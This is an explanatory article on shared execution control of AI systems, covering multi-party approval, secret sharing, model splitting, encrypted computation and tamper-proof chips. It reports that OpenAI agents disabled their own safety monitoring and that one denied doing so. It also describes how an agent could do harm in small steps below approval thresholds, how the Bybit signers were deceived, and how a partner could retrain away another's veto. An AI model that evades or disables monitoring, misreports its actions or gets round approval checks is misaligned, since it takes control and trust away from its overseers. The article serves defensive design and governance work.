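# Shareable execution control: letting several people or institutions jointly control one AI system

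## What it means to share control of one AI system

Shareable execution control lets several stakeholders, which may be people, firms or states, each control some aspect of how an AI system runs. In the simplest case, a program starts only after two people have each entered a password. More ambitious designs split the trained model between companies, or block an action by the system until several institutions approve it.

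The term "shareable execution control" comes from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a research agenda that lists 29 directions of technical work that might lower the risk of human extinction from AI. Shareable execution control is Direction 25, sketched in about a page. Critch and Krueger expected outsiders to want a say in any system powerful enough to have a large impact. They also thought the builders might disagree about how to use the system once it worked, because they had never settled the question while success looked doubtful.

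### The proposal in ARCHES

Critch and Krueger begin with the example of a hiring committee, which usually turns down a candidate if one member is strongly enough opposed. Teams work better when nobody is unhappy enough to leave, and one person's strong objection may point to trouble that the whole company would have with the hire. Critch and Krueger note that this second reason holds only if the committee represents the company reasonably well. The usefulness of a veto, the power to block a decision by withholding agreement, therefore depends on who holds it.

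In one hypothetical AI scenario, the Alpha Institute worries about the risks that the Beta Institute might take with a new AI technology. Alpha therefore grants Beta some direct control over Alpha's use of the technology, and in exchange Beta grants Alpha similar control over Beta's use. The institutes remain separate organisations, but each accepts limits on its own use so that it can limit the other's.

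One of the trade's two aims is to take some pressure off races. If only the builder of a powerful system has a say in its first uses, everyone who wants a say has a reason to build one first and to skimp on safety. A share in the controls of somebody else's system weakens that reason. The size of the effect depends on what the racers want, since a share matters a lot to a team that fears its rival's plans but little to one that wants the technology to itself. Companies that share control may also come close to the collusion that antitrust law forbids.

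The other aim is to curb what Critch and Krueger call idiosyncratic risk-taking. Suppose that each of two groups would endanger the public to advance its own cause, such as a political agenda. Harm to the public hurts both groups, but each cause matters to only one of them. If they share control, both have a reason to oppose each risk and only one has a reason to take it. This works when the groups favour different risks. Two firms with the same commercial reason to release early might both agree to do so. Critch and Krueger add that a larger governing body may coordinate badly, and that its members may each leave a well-known danger to someone else.

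Critch and Krueger suggest sharing control through a program that needs several users' passwords or, more generally, through secure multi-party computation, in which parties jointly compute a result on data that none of them can read. Stakeholders who distrust purely cryptographic locks might prefer to hold physically separate pieces of the system. Critch and Krueger also consider federated learning, in which many participants each train a shared model on their own data, but they note that taking part gives no participant special power over the whole system, such as the power to shut it down.

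They warn of a side effect that is something like blackmail. Once a society depends on a system, anyone who can shut it down can also threaten to. They would give such access only to highly secure and trustworthy institutions and make it revocable after suspected abuse, but they do not settle who would hold the power to revoke it. They also argue that if a surprise shutdown would cause widespread harm, that is a reason not to build the system in the first place. If stakeholders stop a shared system too often, it is no longer worth sharing.

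### Control as a fallback

In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger divide what people need to delegate work to an AI system into comprehension (understanding how it works and what it will do), instruction (conveying what it should do) and control. They use "control" narrowly, to mean the ability to keep or regain command of a situation when comprehension and instruction have failed. In their example, a chief executive, Alice, explains her wishes to an employee, Bob, but also keeps the power to cancel his building access if he starts to behave erratically.

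Critch and Krueger argue that pulling the plug deserves separate treatment from other instructions because it overrides every other channel. They call control measures stop-gaps, and a stop-gap has to work when the stakeholders no longer understand the system or cannot get it to follow orders. A scheme that relies on the AI model to count the votes and respect the result fails in that situation. The counting therefore belongs in an enforcement point, a component outside the model that checks approvals and releases or blocks the action.

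Sharing control also differs from combining preferences, because it determines whether the system may act rather than what it should aim for. The neighbouring entries in ARCHES cover combining preferences. Direction 22 concerns systems that model how a committee deliberates, so that they can fill in details the committee never discussed. Direction 23 concerns helping people resolve disagreements about facts, and Direction 24 concerns finding plans that people can accept while they still disagree, perhaps by weighting their different goals.

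If an AI system distributes electricity across two countries, a method for combining preferences gives a rule for who loses power in a shortage, while shared control determines whether the system may disconnect a region without both governments' approval. Either can exist without the other. The system could weigh both countries' wishes fairly and still run on servers that one of them can reprogram. Or both countries might hold vetoes but have no agreed idea of fairness, in which case the system sits idle whenever they disagree. Critch and Krueger do not always separate the two ideas. When discussing how to avoid races, they describe a system that takes in the beliefs and values of several users as easier to control jointly. They also expect progress on resolving disagreements to make shared control more workable, which seems right, since people who can settle an argument have less need to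 block each other.

### Four powers that stakeholders can share

"Execution" covers several powers, and stakeholders can share one of them while leaving another in a single pair of hands.

The most basic form of control is the power to start the system and keep it running. Anyone with enough computers and all of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it. To share this power, the stakeholders must ensure that no single one of them holds the full weights in usable form. They can divide the model, keep it encrypted or secret-shared while it runs, or use chips that run it only with everyone's permission.

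Several parties can also share control of a single action, such as a payment, an email or a command to a power station. They can do this through multi-party authorisation, a check that lets an action proceed only after a set number of distinct, authorised people have approved it. It takes care to identify where the action happens and who controls the steps that lead to it. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026), a framework for high-risk automated systems, gives the example of a bank transfer by an AI agent. The action is the posting of the transfer to the ledger; the proposal, the authorisation and the delivery of the command are only prerequisites. Adding components to a system does not by itself give more parties a share of control, and the framework compares two set-ups with the same number of components. In one, a single party controls every step that involves discretion, so whoever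 authorises the transfer can also carry it out. In the other, a separately controlled record preserves refusals as well as approvals, and the parties able to make the transfer cannot erase evidence that contradicts their account.

The power to change the system is a separate one and is easy to overlook. It covers new weights, code and standing instructions, as well as edits to the list of people whose approval counts. A stakeholder who can edit that list without the others' approval can cancel everyone else's veto. Multi-party authorisation can also govern changes, by treating each change as an action that needs approval. If the parties have divided the model between them, training the whole model further already requires all of them.

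Finally, members decide by vote whether to stop the system, and the number who must agree to stop it can differ from the number who must agree to start it. Critch and Krueger describe a problem that ordinary committees do not face. A member who suspects that the system is dangerous may hesitate to propose a shutdown that the others could vote down, because the system might learn of the proposal and make a later shutdown harder. They want committees to have somewhere private to talk.

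### The narrower problem of shared model governance

Part of this agenda is also called shared model governance. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, define this as distributing control over a model's training or inference (running the trained model on an input) so that either can go ahead only if all parties agree. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) used the term before ARCHES, in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, where they asked whether two or more parties could train a model together such that each had to consent to every pass of data through it.

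The reasons for sharing control here are more commercial than the ones in ARCHES. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) describes how partners who pool their data, computers or researchers could use shared control to make sure that they all receive a share of the profits. It also describes how a firm could share governance with an outside body to prove that it complies with a law or a norm. If the firm needs that body's consent for every use of the model, the body will know how and when the firm uses it. Reuel and colleagues add the case of state-backed institutes from different countries that want to do AI research together.

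Shared model governance is narrower than Direction 25, which leaves open what the parties control and what voting rule they use. Under shared model governance, the parties consent to running a computation, whether its output is a poem or a bank transfer. The definition also requires every party's consent for each run, so any one party can halt the model by refusing. This rules out an arrangement in which, say, three of five parties may run the model and two objectors may stop it.

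### Counting approvals, signing them and splitting a secret

Almost every mechanism for shared control uses a k-of-n rule, under which a command takes effect once k of the n stakeholders agree. A 1-of-n rule lets any stakeholder act alone, while a unanimous (n-of-n) rule gives each one a veto. In between, it takes n − k + 1 refusals to block a command, so any two members can block under a 4-of-5 rule, but a 3-of-5 rule requires three. For shutdown commands, Critch and Krueger mention full consensus for some systems and unilateral authority for others.

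The enforcement point can use digital signatures to check that an approval is genuine. A digital signature is a number that the signer computes from one exact message and a private key, and anybody can check it with the matching public key. It therefore shows what the signer agreed to, whereas a password shows only that somebody who knew it was present. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, specifies the procedure in its *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023). A hash function condenses the message into a short digest, and the signing algorithm combines the digest with the private key. If someone alters the amount in a payment order after the signing, the check fails. The signer also cannot easily disown the signature later. An enforcement point can store n public keys, none of which is secret, and release a command when it has valid signatures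 for k of them. This depends on the stakeholders guarding their private keys, since a thief's signature looks the same as the owner's.

Signatures do not help with something that has to stay locked, such as the key to a set of encrypted weights. If every stakeholder has a copy of the key, any of them can act alone, and if only one has it, the others have no control. Padlocks can solve this in principle. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes a puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They need 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. There are 462 ways to choose five people from eleven, and each group of five needs a different lock that it cannot open.

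Shamir's own method, secret sharing, replaces the locks with a curve. Two points determine a straight line and one point does not, so a line will do for a 2-of-3 rule. Let the secret be 7. The person who deals out the shares picks a random slope, say 4, and works modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The line is

$$f(x) = 7 + 4x \pmod{11}$$

and the secret is its value at x = 0. The shares are three other points on it. At x = 1 the sum is 11, which leaves 0; at x = 2 it is 15, which leaves 4; at x = 3 it is 19, which leaves 8. The stakeholders receive (1, 0), (2, 4) and (3, 8).

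Any two of them can get back to 7:

- From (1, 0) and (2, 4), the line rises by 4 per step. One step back from 0 is −4, and −4 is 7 modulo 11.
- From (2, 4) and (3, 8), the slope is again 4. Two steps back from 4 is 4 − 8 = −4, which is 7.
- From (1, 0) and (3, 8), the line rises by 8 over two steps, so the slope is 4, and one step back from 0 gives 7.

The holder of (1, 0) can't learn anything about the secret from that share alone. If the secret were 3, a slope of 8 would explain the share, because 3 + 8 = 11, which leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 11. If the secret were 9, a slope of 2 would explain it. Each of the eleven possible secrets from 0 to 10 fits with exactly one slope, and the dealer drew the slope at random, so the share doesn't rule out any secret or make one likelier than another. The same holds for the other two shares. If the dealer didn't take remainders, the second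 share would be (2, 15), and its holder could work out that the secret is odd, because 15 minus twice any whole-number slope is odd.

For larger k, the dealer uses a polynomial of degree k − 1 instead of a line, with a prime larger than both the secret and n. Some stakeholders can be given more shares than others. Shamir describes a company whose cheques need three shares, where the president holds three, each vice-president two and each other executive one. The president can therefore sign alone, while a vice-president needs one colleague. Shamir also notes that the dealer can issue new shares of the same secret from time to time, so that stolen old shares cannot be combined with new ones.

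A key split into shares is most vulnerable when the shares are combined. Shamir's cheque-signing machine reads three cards, rebuilds the company's key, signs, and destroys the copy. The whole key briefly exists in one place, and everyone has to trust the machine to destroy it. Threshold signing schemes avoid this by having the parties compute the signature jointly from their shares, without rebuilding the key. NIST (2026) has issued its first call for public submissions of threshold schemes, covering signing, decryption and key generation, and has scheduled 24 preview talks on them for September and October 2026.

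## Requiring several people to approve an action

Two hospitals and a software firm share a database of patient records, which an AI agent maintains. The agent has copied the records to a new system and asks to delete the old production database, which doctors have been using. The three stakeholders have agreed on a 2-of-3 rule for deletions, and each has named an approver: Dana at the first hospital, Emil at the second and Farah at the software firm.

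*Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) specifies in detail how several parties can authorise requests like this one. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises internet protocols. It is an individual draft from one company, EMILIA Protocol, Inc., and not an adopted standard. Version 04 dates from September 2026 and expires in March 2027. EP-QUORUM builds on a companion draft, *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), which covers the single approval.

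### One request under a 2-of-3 rule

The request to delete the database goes through six steps:

1. The agent writes out the exact action: the operation, the database's full identifier, the agent's own name, the version of the approval policy and the time. A program puts this record into a fixed format, so that the same content always gives the same bytes, and hashes it into a short digest.
2. A coordinating service prepares a form for each approver. The form contains the digest of the action, a digest of the policy, the address of the server that will act on the approval, a random number and an expiry time.
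3. Each approver's device displays the action, using the same record that the program hashed. Dana unlocks her private key with a fingerprint or PIN and signs her form, and Emil signs his. Farah is in a meeting and doesn't answer. The keys stay on the approvers' devices, so the coordinating service can't sign for anyone.
4. The enforcement point hashes the action it is about to carry out, compares the result with the digest on the forms, and checks both signatures and the other conditions of the policy. If anything is missing or unreadable, it blocks the action.
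5. The enforcement point marks the approval as used and releases the command.
6. The coordinating service adds the action, the forms and the signatures to a log in which later tampering shows. An auditor with the right public keys can repeat the checks offline.

Because each signature covers the digest, nobody can collect approvals for deleting a test database and use them to delete the production one. The signatures must come from two different people and two different keys. If somebody has enrolled one phone under both Dana's name and Emil's, the check on keys catches it, but the check on names doesn't. Neither check helps if one person has enrolled two phones under two names, so the system relies on whoever keeps the list of approvers to prevent that.

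Nobody can approve their own request, since otherwise a requester could satisfy a 2-of-3 rule by persuading just one other person. In the example, the agent made the request. If Dana had told it to, she could apparently still approve, because Schrock compares the approvers with the initiator, not with whoever instructed it. A careful policy would exclude her too.

By default, all approvals must come within 15 minutes of the first. This keeps anyone from using Monday's approval on Friday, when the new system may have failed and the old database may be the only copy left. The limit also gives an attacker who already has Dana's signature little time to trick or threaten Emil. Because the check compares the times written on the forms, the enforcement point needs its own reliable clock. Each approval also works only once, so if the staff restore the database from a backup, the old approvals can't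 delete it again.

The companion draft also prevents approvals of separate requests from being combined. Suppose only Dana approves one request, and the agent tries again ten minutes later, when only Emil approves. Somebody could put the two signatures together and claim a quorum. All the forms for one request therefore carry the same random identifier, which the coordinating service can't choose. The enforcement point must also get the policy and the list of approvers from a source that it trusts independently. Otherwise an attacker with one valid signature could attach a policy that requires only one.

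Approvers can also sign a refusal. The companion draft treats a refusal as final, while EP-QUORUM lets the party relying on the approvals weigh one member's refusal as adverse evidence. The stakeholders therefore have to decide whether Farah's refusal ends the request, which would give each approver a veto, or whether Dana and Emil can outvote her.

EP-QUORUM is still at an early stage. It has an optional mode in which approvers sign in a set order, with each signature building on the previous one. Up to version 03, this mode did not work as Schrock had claimed, because somebody could prepare all the forms in advance and have the approvers sign them in reverse. Version 04 addresses this by making each approver sign a digest of the previous approver's completed signature. Schrock offers no formal proof that the fix works, and one team wrote all three programs that test it.

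### Where the check has to sit

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). An agent could do the same to any enforcement point it can edit or switch off.

In the strongest arrangement Schrock describes, the database server itself verifies the approvals before it deletes anything. A weaker arrangement puts a separate program between the agent and the database credentials. This protects against mistakes by the agent and against attackers who manipulate it, but an operator who can change the program's code can bypass it.

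When several institutions share control, even the strong arrangement doesn't stop whoever administers the database server from deleting the database without any signatures. If the software firm administers the server, it can delete the database without the approvals that the agent needs from the hospitals.

### One approver or several

Many schemes require only one verified approver. The companion draft does so by default, and a coding agent normally asks only the person using it. A single approval can still be limited to one exact action, a set period and one use, and it leaves a good record of who allowed what. But one stolen key or one careless or dishonest employee is enough to defeat it. Stakeholders who didn't supply the approver also have no say.

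A second approver makes all of these failures less likely but adds some delay. Two approvers can still collude, and someone can coerce them both. Schrock claims only that the approvers' names and signatures will be on record afterwards.

### Approval without a complete key

Dana and Emil each sent a signature, and the enforcement point counted them. Some systems can't count signatures. An older cryptocurrency account, for example, accepts one signature under one key, so whoever has the key controls the account.

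Threshold signatures allow several people to share such an account. To create the key in pieces, each member picks a random number and divides it among all the members by secret sharing, then adds up the pieces they receive to get their own share of the key. The complete key is the sum of all the random numbers, but nobody ever computes it, even during signing. To sign, k members each produce a partial signature from their share, and software combines these into one ordinary signature.

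The combined signature can hide which members took part, which is a problem if the stakeholders want to know who approved a harmful action. A member's server could also use its share automatically. Schrock therefore argues that combining shares of a secret proves only that enough shares were present, not that any person reviewed the action.

Porechna (2026), in *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures*, proposes a way to get threshold approval from ordinary signatures. The motive is quantum computing. Standard signatures based on hash functions should withstand quantum computers, but computing them jointly is prohibitively expensive. In Porechna's design, which is meant for the custody of digital assets, each approver signs in the ordinary way. The approvers also jointly produce a one-time number, the seal:

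$$\text{seal} = ax + b$$

Here x comes from hashing the action, while a and b are secret numbers that the members hold only in shares. A toy version modulo 11 shows how it works. Let a be 3 and b be 5, with a 2-of-3 rule:

| | Share of a | Share of b | Result when x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 5 | 9 | 5 × 4 + 9 = 29, which leaves 7 |
| Emil | 7 | 2 | 7 × 4 + 2 = 30, which leaves 8 |
| Farah | 9 | 6 | 9 × 4 + 6 = 42, which leaves 9 |

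The results lie on a line, just as shares of a secret do. The line rises by 1 from Dana's 7 to Emil's 8, so one step before Dana's result it is at 6. This matches the seal computed directly, since 3 × 4 + 5 = 17, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 11. Nobody had to reveal a or b to compute the seal from the results.

The enforcement point doesn't hold a or b either. During set-up it received a hash of each member's shares. Each approver now reveals their shares, and the enforcement point checks them against the hashes. Revealed shares can't be reused, so the next action needs a new a and b. The members can prepare these in bulk. For 10,000 actions, each of 20 members sends about 12 megabytes.

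The seal adds a second obstacle for thieves. Somebody who has copied Dana's and Emil's signing keys can pass any check that only counts signatures, but can't produce the seal without their shares, which Dana and Emil can store elsewhere. The exception is when both have already approved another action with the same unused a and b, because they have then published those shares. Porechna has written a demonstration program, and the design still needs an enforcement point that can run custom checks. Enforcement points for AI agents usually can, but counting signatures is simpler there, so the seal is worth the added complexity mainly where the stakeholders expect thieves to get several keys at once.

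### Two-person rules in use

Anthropic applies a two-person rule to its models' weights. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025), an employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The access then times out automatically. These controls are meant to reduce the chance that an attacker who takes over one account can reach the weights.

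This rule protects the model but doesn't control what it does once it is running, such as sending an email or deleting a database. Anthropic calls the second authorisation peer review and doesn't describe giving any outside stakeholder a share of control. The rule is also part of a security standard that isn't meant to stop "sophisticated insiders", a group that includes anyone who can request time-limited access to systems that process the weights. The standard therefore doesn't promise to stop two such people acting together.

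Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act will apply to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera with a database. Under the current text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces, an organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. They may work for the same organisation, and the article doesn't require signatures or an enforcement point.

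The requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police and border agencies are obvious users of the technology, so this exception could remove much of the rule's effect. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, the requirement applies from 2 December 2027. It covers systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

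### Signing something other than what the screen shows

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, out of a wallet that needed at least three signers. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) reconstruct the theft in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. The attackers had compromised the computer of a developer at Safe{Wallet}, whose web page Bybit's staff used for signing, and altered the page's code. When a signer approved what looked like a routine transfer, the code sent a different transaction to the signer's device. It then restored the original details so that the next signer would also see a routine transfer. The transaction they actually signed replaced the wallet's program with one the attackers controlled.

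The signatures were genuine and covered the exact transaction the wallet carried out. More signers would probably not have helped, since they would all have looked at the same false page. At best, the signers' own devices showed the real transaction as long strings of code, with one telltale field set to 1 instead of 0.

Rivas and colleagues recommend devices that show owners, in readable form, what they are about to sign. A simpler wallet that allowed only ordinary transfers would have made this easier. They also suggest that an internal service at Bybit could have checked transactions against preset policies.

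Schrock requires the approver's device to build its display from the record that the program hashed. This rule would not have been enough at Bybit, because the attackers controlled the page that would have had to follow it. For the highest stakes, Schrock adds a second display, run by someone other than the coordinating service, but concedes that mathematics cannot guarantee what an approver saw. An AI agent can also try to persuade the approver. The companion draft lets the agent attach a reason of up to 280 characters to its request, and tells the approver's device to treat this text as untrusted.

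### Approvers who stop reading

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests stop paying close attention to them. Claude Code, a coding agent, used to ask its user's permission before running most commands. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue because most of the commands were presumably harmless, but users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. About 62% of users had at some point switched the prompts off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands.

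Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused it early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, which may have lowered their overall score but doesn't explain why they got worse as the session went on. However, each tester answered many requests alone, and approvers who see two requests a month may well read them.

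Schrock draws the same lesson and reserves EP-QUORUM for rare actions with serious consequences. Extra approvers can do harm if each assumes the others have checked the request. Schrock suggests recording how long approvers take and how often they refuse, because signing moments after a request appears suggests the approver didn't read it. Organisations can also run drills, with the approvers' consent, in which the description on screen doesn't match the actual action.

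An automated check could handle routine commands and leave only the serious ones to people. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. When several stakeholders share an agent, whoever configures the check decides which requests the approvers see, so changes to the check should need the same 2-of-3 approval as a deletion.

### Harm in small steps

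If only large actions need approval, an agent can do a lot of damage with small ones. Suppose the agent needs approval to delete the hospitals' database. Without approval, it could still shorten the time for which the server keeps backups and then overwrite the records a few hundred at a time. No single step is a deletion, but the data would be gone within weeks. This could happen even if the agent isn't trying to evade anyone, since almost any long task consists of small steps.

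One answer is to limit how much an agent can do without approval. Schrock mentions limits on how fast an agent may act, and the stakeholders could, for instance, require approval once it has changed 1,000 records in a day. Porechna suggests that members could enforce a cumulative limit on a running total that they hold in secret shares, so that no single member could read it. This suggestion is only a sketch, and each such policy would need its own proof of correctness. Such limits also apply only to quantities that someone has thought to count.

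OpenAI has built a monitor that reviews an agent's whole course of action for signs that the agent is getting around a restriction, and can pause the session and alert the user. In a shared system, it could alert all the approvers. The monitor will still miss some attempts to get around restrictions and interrupt some harmless plans, and the stakeholders have to trust whoever runs it.

Approvers could also sign a whole plan instead of each step. The 39% rejection rate in Claude Code suggests that people read plans more carefully than single commands. Schrock's companion draft requires a new approval when a plan grows beyond what the approvers signed. Plans are hard to write, though, because listing every command would leave approvers with hundreds to read, while a broad instruction such as "move the records to the new system" lets the agent decide what that includes.

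## Dividing the model or locking the chips so that no party can run it alone

Suppose three companies encrypt the weights of a model they own together and divide the key by secret sharing, so that all three must contribute their shares to decrypt the file. They combine their shares and load the model onto one company's server. That company now has the weights in readable form, so it can copy them and run the model again without the other two's shares.

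The companies can make consent necessary for every run only if no single company has access to the complete, readable weights while the model runs.

### Splitting the model between its layers

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer does a calculation with its own weights and passes the result to the next. In the model splitting that Martic and colleagues proposed, each party holds different layers. Their example has Alice holding the first layer and Bob the rest, and the two train the model in five steps, which they repeat for each batch of data:

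1. Alice runs the data through the first layer.
2. She sends the resulting numbers, called activations, to Bob.
3. Bob runs the activations through the remaining layers and compares the model's answers with the correct ones. He then works backwards through his layers to find out how each weight should change.
4. He sends Alice the gradients, which are numbers that describe how her activations should have differed.
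5. Alice uses the gradients to adjust the first layer.

Using the trained model takes only a forward pass, in which Alice computes her activations and Bob turns them into an answer. If Alice stops, Bob's layers have no input, and if Bob stops, Alice has only a list of intermediate numbers, so each can veto any run. Splitting the model adds little overhead, since together they do the same arithmetic as a single owner would and only have to send some numbers back and forth.

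The weakness is that Bob can read and copy everything he holds. If he wants to be rid of Alice's veto, he can fill the missing layer with random numbers and train the model until it works again. Martic and colleagues call this the model-completion problem. They assume a strong attacker, who has every weight except the missing ones and all the training data, or the simulator in which the model learned. They measure the hardness of the attacker's task as a ratio:

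$$\text{hardness}(\alpha)=\inf_{T'}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{C_{T'}(\alpha)}{C_{T}(\alpha)}\right]$$

Here α is the performance the attacker wants to recover, from 0 for an untrained model to 1 for the original at its best. The original training needed C_T(α) steps to reach that level, and the attacker needs C_T′(α) steps with the retraining method T′. The 𝔼 averages over the randomness in training, and the inf selects the available method that needs the fewest steps. If the original reached its best performance after 100,000 steps and Bob recovers it in 40,000, the hardness at full performance is 0.4. A hardness of 1 means that retraining takes Bob as many steps as training from scratch.

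Martic and colleagues trained two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also trained three agents by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error for a reward. A3C and Rainbow were trained on Atari games, and IMPALA on the game-like tasks of DeepMind Lab. They then wiped one layer or block at a time and tried up to four ways of retraining. Retraining the whole model, including the layers the attacker already had, usually worked best.

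Full recovery took about 40% as much training as the original model in many settings. Partial recovery often took much less, which matters because a thief may settle for a slightly worse model.

The number of missing weights hardly affected how hard they were to replace. Martic and colleagues found no significant difference in hardness between a version of AlexNet with 50% wider layers and one with 50% narrower layers, although the wider one had about ten times as many weights. Two partners who each hold half the weights therefore may not have equal power. In A3C, for instance, the lower layers (those nearest the input) were often harder to replace than the upper ones.

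The reinforcement-learning agents were harder to complete than the classifiers. An agent with a missing layer plays badly, so it no longer produces the experience it needs to learn from. Completing the Rainbow agent became much easier when the attacker had a record of the original agent's play. Partners who split an agent should therefore agree on who keeps the logs of its play.

The 40% is only an upper bound on the protection, which is defined by the retraining method that needs the least compute. The experiments covered four methods, and a more efficient one would lower the figure. Martic and colleagues also point out that a real attacker might have activations from earlier runs, as Bob would. If Bob also knows the inputs, he can train a substitute to imitate Alice's layer directly, which may take far less compute than retraining until the whole model's answers are right.

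These results date from 2018, and none of the models was a large language model. Today's large language models may be easier to complete, at least partially, because they have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. ResNet50 also has skip connections, and it regained partial performance with a much smaller share of its original training than AlexNet, which lacks them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adapts the idea to treaties between states. An internationally monitored data centre would compute a small but necessary part of a model, such as one layer, and the country's other data centres, which could stay secret, would compute the rest. Inspectors would know about every run without visiting most of the computers, and they could presumably block a run by refusing to compute their layer.

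For this to work, the monitored layer has to be very hard to reverse-engineer or imitate, which is the model-completion problem again. The monitored site also has to be secure against insiders from the host country. Because the inspectors would see activations instead of text, Scher and Thiergart suggest that the other data centres also send in the text, and that the monitored one re-run a small fraction of the work to check that everything matches. They rate the feasibility as medium and estimate that development would take one to five years.

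### Calculating on weights that nobody can read

Under secure multi-party computation, the parties split each weight into shares, and one share alone is a random number. If a weight is 7 and the arithmetic is modulo 11, as before, Alice might get 3 and Bob 4. To multiply the weight by an input of 2 that they both know, each doubles their share, which gives 6 and 8. These add up to 14, which is 3 modulo 11, the same result as 7 × 2.

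If the input is secret too, they have to exchange messages. A common method uses two random numbers, a and b, and their product c, all of which the parties hold only in shares. To multiply a weight x by an input y, they tell each other just enough to work out d = x − a and e = y − b. These look random and give nothing away about x or y. The product is

$$xy = de + db + ea + c$$

and each party can compute its own share of the right-hand side alone.

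Alice can't work out d or e without Bob's contribution, so Bob can stop the model at the next multiplication by not answering. Each multiplication also uses up a fresh a, b and c. If an outside dealer supplies them, the dealer can stop the model too, even if the stakeholders didn't intend that.

How the parties share the weights also determines who governs the model. With 3-of-3 sharing, each of the three parties has a veto, and one broken server stops the model. With 2-of-3 sharing, any two parties hold enough shares to run the model without the third, although some protocols expect all three to be online, in which case the two would first have to switch protocols. Parties with enough shares to run the model can also combine them to rebuild the weights. Two members of a 2-of-3 group could do this in secret, and either could then run the model alone.

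Homomorphic encryption can let stakeholders veto the release of an answer after the model has run. An operator's computer calculates on encrypted weights and inputs and gets an encrypted answer that it can't read. The stakeholders, who each hold a share of the key, then decide whether to decrypt the answer. They need some way to check what they are decrypting, since a dishonest operator could send them the encrypted weights instead of an answer.

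Both methods are slow. In 2018, Martic and colleagues estimated that each multiplication takes more than 1,000 times as much computation with homomorphic encryption and more than 24 times as much with multi-party computation, which also needs a lot of communication. They concluded that neither method could train large neural networks, so they proposed splitting the model.

*Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) gives more recent figures, which cover the use of a trained model. The tests ran BERT-Base, a language model with 110 million weights that reads text but doesn't write it, on Nvidia's A6000 graphics card with inputs of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). They compared homomorphic encryption with two kinds of two-party computation. The first, share conversion, switches between two types of share for the harder operations and needs many rounds of messages. The second, the prepared-key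 method, needs fewer rounds, but somebody has to generate and deliver large single-use keys beforehand.

Seconds per input, one input at a time:

| Connection between the parties | Share conversion | Prepared keys | Prepared keys, without the preparation | Homomorphic encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local, 1 GB per second | 9.1 | 24 | 2.3 | 149 |
| Long-distance, 70 MB per second | 243 | 301 | 47 | 149 |
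| Long-distance, 1 GB per second | 187 | 55 | 34 | 149 |
| Long-distance, 50 GB per second | 183 | 38 | 33 | 149 |

Without any protection, a card like this needs only a few milliseconds. The long-distance rows apply to stakeholders who distrust each other, because they will want to keep their servers apart. Huang and colleagues calculated the network delays from the number and size of the messages. They also had to estimate the figure for homomorphic encryption because the largest layer didn't fit in the card's memory.

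Processing inputs in batches is much faster, because the parties wait for each round of messages only once per batch. In batches of 128, share conversion over the 1 GB long-distance connection processes one input about every seven seconds. At that rate, a jointly run model the size of BERT-Base could classify about 500 requests an hour as safe or unsafe. A chatbot would be far slower, because its model is many times larger and has to run again for every token it writes.

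The prepared-key method also shows how much power a dealer can have. In a test with a small image classifier, 200 batches needed about 3.8 terabytes of keys. When the stored keys ran out, some jobs waited more than 300 seconds for the dealer to deliver more.

Researchers built these systems to protect privacy, not to enforce consent. They let a hospital, for instance, use a company's model without showing the company its scans. In the homomorphic encryption systems that Huang and colleagues tested, the client encrypts its input but the server leaves the weights unencrypted, so the server's owner can run the model without anyone else's consent. Stakeholders who wanted a veto would have to encrypt the weights as well, which would add overhead beyond what the table shows.

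### Chips that need several signatures

Trusted execution environments avoid most of this overhead, because the chip calculates on ordinary numbers inside its sealed area. The stakeholders could release the key to the weights only to a chip that proves it is running an agreed program, and that program could require k signatures before each run.

Everyone then has to trust the chip's seal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a series of vulnerabilities in SGX, Intel's version, and notes that such systems are generally not designed to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. This is a serious gap if the stakeholder who houses the chip is one the others want to restrain.

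*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stronger seal, called FlexHEG. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold the AI chip and a second processor, the guarantee processor, between the chip and the outside world. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

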